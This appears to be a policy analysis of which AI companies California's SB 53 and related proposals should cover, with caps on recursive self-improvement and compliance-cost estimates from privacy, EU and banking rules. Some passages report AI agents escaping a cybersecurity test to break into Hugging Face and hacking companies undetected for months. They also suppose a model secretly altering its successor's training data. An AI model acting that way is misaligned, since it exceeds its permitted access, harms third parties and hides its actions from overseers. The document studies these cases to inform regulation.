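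The report also appears to widen the developer-size condition. In Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026), AVERI, a non-profit that promotes independent audits of AI companies, agreed that heavy investment in AI research should make a company a large frontier developer whatever its revenue. This would extend the condition to a new laboratory that spends heavily but has little revenue. Thomas Woodside, a co-founder of the Secure AI Project, which sponsored SB 53, also welcomed "fixing scoping in existing state laws".

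Legislators who want to cover the efficient models of 2026 would also have to change the compute threshold or add an alternative trigger. The state's annual review of the law's definitions is the more obvious place to propose either change.

The broadest recommendation, as the Governor of California summarises it, is baseline standards and independent testing for all AI companies. Read literally, this would cover the start-up with the health-advice chatbot and the laboratory with the virus-sequence model, two organisations that almost no other rule covers.

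A law that covers every company still needs triggers to determine which tests each one must pay for, unless all must pay for the same tests. Biological training data would be one sensible trigger. Universal duties work best when they require very little work, such as filling in a short form about what data a model was trained on and what it is for. A regulator could then use the answers to find the few small laboratories worth examining.

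### AI that develops its successors

The report also proposes a power to cap recursive self-improvement, which the Governor of California defines as an AI model designing its own successor without human input. This is an activity trigger, but for activity inside the developer rather than at a customer's business. The trigger could cover a dangerous project before the developer had a finished model to test or a product to sell.

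The words "without human input" would make the trigger easy to evade. If an AI system proposes 1,000 changes to its successor and an employee approves them all without reading them, the company can say that a human took part. A measure of how much of the work AI does would be harder to avoid. According to Lost Coast Outpost, the report takes a step toward such a measure by recommending that developers disclose how much computing they use to automate AI development. Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the think tank LawAI, described the proposal as a ban on recursive self-improvement, while the governor described it as a power to cap such improvement.

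State senator Josh Becker introduced a bill on 7 December that would limit the share of computing power the largest laboratories can devote to recursive self-improvement. It would also make them wait before using a new model internally to train others. According to Focal News, the state's emergency services office would review both limits every quarter. Laboratories would publish monthly reports on how they divide their computing power between safety and new capabilities, and independent evaluators would check the reports.

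A limit on the share of computing spent on self-improvement is easier to satisfy than a limit on the amount. Under a 20% cap, a laboratory that used $10 billion of computing a year could spend $2 billion on self-improvement. If the total included computing for customers, and the laboratory doubled that total to $20 billion by selling more subscriptions, it could spend $4 billion. The laboratory would also be the first to decide which experiments counted as self-improvement and which as ordinary research.

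Becker said the bill would apply to the five fastest-moving laboratories, without naming them. A trigger based on rank keeps the number of covered companies small no matter how quickly the industry grows. But a laboratory in sixth place would be exempt even if it were only a week behind the fifth, and it could become covered if a competitor slowed down.

Neither the report's trigger nor Becker's would have applied directly to the Hugging Face break-in, because OpenAI's agents were taking a cybersecurity test, not designing a new model. This is a reason for such a trigger to supplement a broader incident definition rather than replace it.

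### What a few cases can establish

The break-in alone is enough to show a gap in SB 53's definition, which requires deaths, injuries or other narrow conditions whatever the model's compute. But the three cases cannot show how often a trigger fails, and they involve only two companies, both large, American and closely watched. None shows how a small developer would respond to a threshold, or whether a data trigger would identify a dangerous biological model. The State of California refers to apparent attempts by individuals to make biological weapons with AI products, but gives no details that would show which trigger could have covered those products.

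The known incidents are only those that somebody noticed. According to Newsom's order, AI agents in some instances worked undetected for months to hack other companies. A developer with weak monitoring might find none of its incidents and so look safer than OpenAI, which acknowledged 80. It is also hard to tell when a rule has worked, because if a company improves its controls and avoids a reportable accident, there is no accident to study.

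Well-known incidents also affect what legislators write next. Newsom asked for a definition that covers the incidents already reported. That definition will probably cover agents that escape from a cybersecurity test in future, but it might miss a model that secretly alters its successor's training data. It might also miss a model that helps a novice grow a virus at the novice's request, because nobody has lost control of the model in that case.

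## Estimates of what compliance costs

Legislators who respond to incidents like these by covering more companies need to know what the extra coverage would cost. Official estimates mostly count the work of meeting a law's duties. But a company also has to find out whether the law covers it, and it may change or drop a product to avoid being covered. The split among these costs depends on which trigger the law uses.

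| Trigger | Finding out whether the law applies | Who meets the duties | What avoiding the law costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Cheap for a specialist, expensive for a developer with mixed data from the web | Often small laboratories | Losing useful data |
| Activity | Legal advice on each product and use | Many firms of all sizes | Dropping a feature or adding human reviewers |
| Customer, by number | Cheap if the firm already counts its users | Large services | Turning users away |
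| Customer, by age or nationality | A check on every customer | Any firm that serves the group | Losing those customers, or withdrawing the product |
| Capability, by compute | Cheap | A few large developers | Training a smaller model |
| Capability, by direct test | The price of the test | Developers whose models fail it | Holding a model back |

A developer can check its training compute against a threshold in an afternoon, but a capability test can cost as much as the laboratory trial of novices.

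### California's rules on automated decisions

The best case for studying an activity trigger is a set of rules from California's privacy regulator, which estimated the cost of compliance before and after it narrowed the rules' scope. The rules apply to businesses that use software to make important decisions about people, such as whether to hire them or lend them money. These businesses must tell people beforehand, let them opt out in many cases, and explain on request how the software reached its result.

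Behnke, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment*, made the first estimate for the agency. They put the first-year cost of a larger package, which also included cybersecurity audits and privacy risk assessments, at $3.5 billion. The rules on automated decisions accounted for $835 million of this, from the formula

first-year cost = businesses under the privacy law × share that use such software × hours × hourly wage

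Researchers estimated that the state's privacy law covered 52,326 businesses. Nobody had data on how many used automated decisions in the ways the draft described, so the researchers tried 25%, 50% and 100% and averaged the results. Based on their own understanding of the rules, they assumed that complying would take a software developer four to six hours a day for 60 working days. At $91.14 an hour, that comes to between $21,874 and $32,810 per business. The total is $286 million with the lowest share and hours, and $1.7 billion with the highest.

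After pressure from business groups, legislators and Governor Newsom, the agency's board narrowed the rules in 2025. They now apply only when software replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in a significant decision. The earlier draft also covered extensive profiling of people and some uses of personal data to train software. LAist's *California regulator weakens AI rules, giving Big Tech more leeway* reported that staff expected the first-year cost to fall to $143 million.

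| | First estimate | After narrowing |
|---|---|---|
| Share of businesses covered | 58% on average | 10% |
| Number of businesses | About 30,500 | 5,233 |
| First-year cost per business | About $27,300 | About $27,300 |
| Total | $835 million | $143 million |

The whole saving therefore comes from the assumed share of businesses. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* (2025) attributes the 10% figure to the agency's "knowledge and expertise". If the true share were 20%, the cost would be $286 million. LAist reports that 90% of businesses would drop out, which compares the new figure with the scenario in which the rules covered everyone. Measured against the average of the three scenarios, the fall is 83%, the saving that the National Law Review gives.

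The package took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency, but businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply with its rules on automated decisions, so these figures are still forecasts.

### What the California estimate leaves out

The calculation assigns no cost to the 47,093 businesses that the narrower rules don't cover. Many of them will have to determine whether they are covered, and may seek legal advice on what "substantially replaces" means. If all 47,093 used five hours of a staff lawyer's time at the $100.61 an hour that Behnke and colleagues assume, the total would be about $24 million. With outside lawyers at $500 an hour, it would be $118 million, nearly as much as the cost of the duties themselves. Narrowing a trigger reduces the number of firms that must meet the duties, but it may not reduce the number that must pay to find out whether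 they are covered.

The estimate also leaves out what businesses do to avoid the rules. Advocates of stronger rules told LAist that a company could escape them by claiming its software only advises a human. Suppose a lender handles 100,000 applications a year. Having a clerk spend three minutes on each would take 5,000 hours and cost about $130,000 at the assessment's clerical wage, far more than complying. Having the clerk approve each one after ten seconds would cost about $7,200, but it would do less for applicants. The quick approval shouldn't count as a human decision, but a regulator would have to prove that nobody was really reviewing the applications.

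Genest and Williams (2024) criticized other omissions in *Comments on August 2024 CPPA SRIA*, written for the California Chamber of Commerce, a business group. The assessment's wage figures exclude health insurance, pensions and other benefits, which they say add at least 30% and would raise the original $835 million to about $1.1 billion. The assessment also excludes companies with no premises in California, although many sell to Californians and some might stop doing so.

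Behnke and colleagues' most important point about automated decisions is that a business must run a manual process for people who opt out. They don't estimate what this would cost, but if 2% of the lender's applicants opted out and each took a clerk half an hour, the lender would spend about $26,000 a year. They assume that all continuing costs together come to 15–30% of the first year's, or $4,100 to $8,200 per business.

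The Chamber had an interest in a high figure, and some of the critique is much weaker. Genest and Williams start from a forecast that AI could raise economic output by 7%, and argue that slowing even a small part of this growth would cost California tens of billions of dollars a year, but they offer no evidence of how much the rules would slow it. The assessment is also biased toward a high estimate in one respect, because it assumes that every business in certain industries handles the data of at least 100,000 people or households. Leaving out those with fewer than five employees would remove about 21,000 businesses and cut the original estimate for automated decisions to about $490 million.

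### Benefits in the same assessment

Behnke and colleagues put no dollar value on the benefits of the automated-decision rules because they had no data on them. If the rules stopped a faulty program from rejecting thousands of qualified tenants, the assessment would include the landlord's programming costs but not the benefit to the tenants. Narrowing the rules therefore appears to save $692 million in the first year at no loss to anyone. Such an estimate can help a legislature compare two ways of providing the same protection, but it can't show whether the protection is worth having.

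The benefits the assessment did count came from audits and risk assessments preventing cybercrime. Genest and Williams found an error in how the researchers projected cybercrime losses. The researchers divided total past growth by the number of years, then compounded the result. If losses rose from $100 to $500 in eight years, this method gives growth of 50% a year, which would turn $100 into more than $2,500 over the same period. The correct rate is about 22%.

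Correcting the growth rates reduces the cybercrime losses projected for 2036 from $105.2 billion to $9.2 billion. The assessment multiplies these losses by five to allow for unreported crime, then assumes that the rules prevent 12.6% of them. With both assumptions unchanged, the benefit in 2036 falls from $66.3 billion to about $5.8 billion. That is still several times the package's cost that year, so the error alone does not prove the critics' claim that the rules would do more harm than good. Their case also depends on their doubts about the 12.6% figure, which the researchers took from an IBM report that did not study audits like these.

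The California Department of Finance (2024) was less critical. It generally accepted the agency's method but asked why investment across the state would end up nearly 36% higher. The agency later raised its ten-year estimate of benefits from $186 billion to $282 billion, even though it had reduced the requirements and delayed the audits. It also lowered its ten-year cost estimate from $9.7 billion to $4.8 billion. Part of that drop came from a new assumption that existing law already required businesses to use a security framework, which led the agency to discount the cost of every audit by 30%. The discount reflects a change in what the agency counted, so businesses will not save that money because of the new draft.

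### The savings claimed for the EU's amendments

Estimates of what the EU saved by amending the AI Act have a similar weakness. The European Commission's *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025) announced savings of up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029 from a whole package of digital laws. For the AI Act, Eunews (2025) reported savings of at least €225 million a year from simpler technical documentation for small and medium-sized companies and some slightly larger ones. Even over four full years, that comes to €900 million, less than a fifth of the €5 billion. Both figures are for the Commission's proposal of November 2025, which legislators changed before adopting it.

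The Jacques Delors Centre, a Berlin think tank, called the package's savings estimates "overly simplistic and one-sided". It argued that several amendments could create loopholes and increase legal uncertainty, and that these effects might outweigh the savings. The Commission counted the paperwork that companies would no longer do, while the think tank also considered how companies would respond to the new wording. If 10,000 companies each spent €20,000 on advice about whether an amended definition covered them, the total of €200 million would cancel most of a year's saving on documentation.

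The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) reports that businesses often wanted clearer guidance more than different rules. Clear examples could reduce the cost of finding out what the rules require without removing any protection. Simpler documentation for smaller companies may also remove information that a regulator needs, even though a faulty hiring program does an applicant the same harm whatever the size of the company that made it.

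### Duties on frontier developers

For frontier developers, compliance includes writing a safety plan, reporting incidents and, in Illinois, paying an outside auditor. California's figures for cybersecurity audits give a rough idea of what an outside review costs. The agency's figures, which it later revised, were $56,250 for a business with less than $100 million in revenue, $150,000 for one with up to $1 billion, and $362,500 for a larger one. Businesses that already used a recognised security framework would pay 30% less.

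An AI audit could cost much more, because the auditor may need experts in biology and hacking as well as access to unreleased models. But even at ten times the largest figure, an audit would cost about $3.6 million, which is 0.7% of the $500 million in revenue at which SB 53's heavier duties begin and about 5% of the cost of a 10^26 FLOP training run at Heim and Koessler's prices. A developer that trains several such models a year could spread the cost of one annual audit over all of them.

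Duties that delay a release can cost far more than an audit. A company that expects to earn $1 billion a year from a new model loses about $82 million in sales from a 30-day delay, although some customers will buy later. When Anthropic withdrew two models for 19 days in June 2026, the cost likewise came mainly from lost use rather than paperwork. An assessment based only on staff hours would leave out most of the cost of a law that lets the government delay a release, and would also leave out any disaster that the delay prevented.

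### Identity checks in banking

A customer trigger can require a company to check people whom the law turns out not to cover. Banks have long done such checks because American law requires them to verify their customers' identities. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs, studied 11 banks and credit unions in *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020). It estimated that complying with the main law against money laundering cost them between $14,000 and $21 million each in 2018. Verifying customers' identities accounted for 29% of the cost on average, slightly more than reporting suspicious activity.

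Compliance took a larger share of operating expenses at smaller banks, about 2% at each of the three smallest and less than 1% at each of the three largest. The sample was too small to represent all banks. The estimates covered only direct costs and left out the customers who gave up on opening an account and the crimes that the checks prevented.

A chatbot company would have many more customers than most banks and would earn much less from each. The cost of finding one customer in the group a law covers is

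cost per covered customer = cost of one check ÷ share of customers in the group

If checking a customer costs $2 and half the customers are in the group that triggers the obligation, the company spends $4 for each one it finds. If only 1% are in the group, it spends $200. Identity triggers therefore cost the most per customer found when the group is small, though a company with ten million users would spend $20 million on checks in either case. A trigger based on the total number of users avoids this cost because the company doesn't need to know who they are.

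### Whether broad triggers favour the largest firms

David Sacks objected to a 10^25 threshold because large laboratories can absorb costs that would cripple their smaller rivals. His objection applies to any duty with a fixed cost. Suppose a law requires $500,000 of work a year. That is 10% of revenue for a firm with $5 million in revenue and 0.01% for one with $5 billion. If both firms normally keep a tenth of their revenue as profit, the cost would equal all of the small firm's profit and 0.1% of the large firm's.

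The cost of real duties usually rises somewhat with the size of the firm. In California's original audit figures, a business with $5 billion in revenue pays more than six times as much as one with $28 million, but it has about 180 times the revenue. The larger business therefore pays a smaller share of its revenue, about 0.007% against 0.2%, though the gap is much narrower than in the imagined law. The agency's revised estimates for the whole package likewise put a small business's continuing costs at $15,831 a year, against $19,750 for a typical one.

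In *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, Trebbi and Zhang measured the share of firms' wage bills that pays for compliance work across the American economy. The share is highest among medium-sized firms. At firms with around 500 employees, it is about 47% higher than at the smallest firms, and it falls again among the largest. To measure it, they identified which tasks in each occupation relate to regulation, as they explain in an article for the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours limited government. An earlier version by Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic (2023) estimated the average at between 1.34% and 3.33% of wages, depending on how broadly they defined compliance, and the total for 2014 at $239 billion.

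Larger firms tend to pay higher wages, so they can spend a smaller share of wages on compliance but more per worker. A firm that spends 2% of an $80,000 average wage on compliance pays $1,600 per worker, while a larger firm that spends 1.8% of a $100,000 average wage pays $1,800. Measuring compliance as a share of wages covers only a firm's own staff. It leaves out fees for outside lawyers and auditors, which may be most of what a small firm spends, and the cost of products that firms never launched. Like most of the other estimates, it does not count the harm that the rules prevent.

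The share is probably low among the smallest firms partly because many American laws exempt them. It therefore doesn't show that small firms would cope easily with a broad AI law that had no exemption. The pattern suggests that a law with a size condition would put firms just large enough to be covered at the greatest disadvantage.

The largest firms gain from extra compliance costs only if those costs fall on their competitors. A law on hiring software could burden thousands of small employers without helping OpenAI or Google sell models. It would help a large software company if smaller rivals stopped selling hiring tools.

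A government could spare small firms a fixed cost by exempting them or by paying it for them. A $50,000 safety test would add more than a third to the $140,000 that the laboratory with the virus-sequence model spent on computing. At that price, a government could test all 57 of the advanced biological tools that RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience assessed for less than $3 million.
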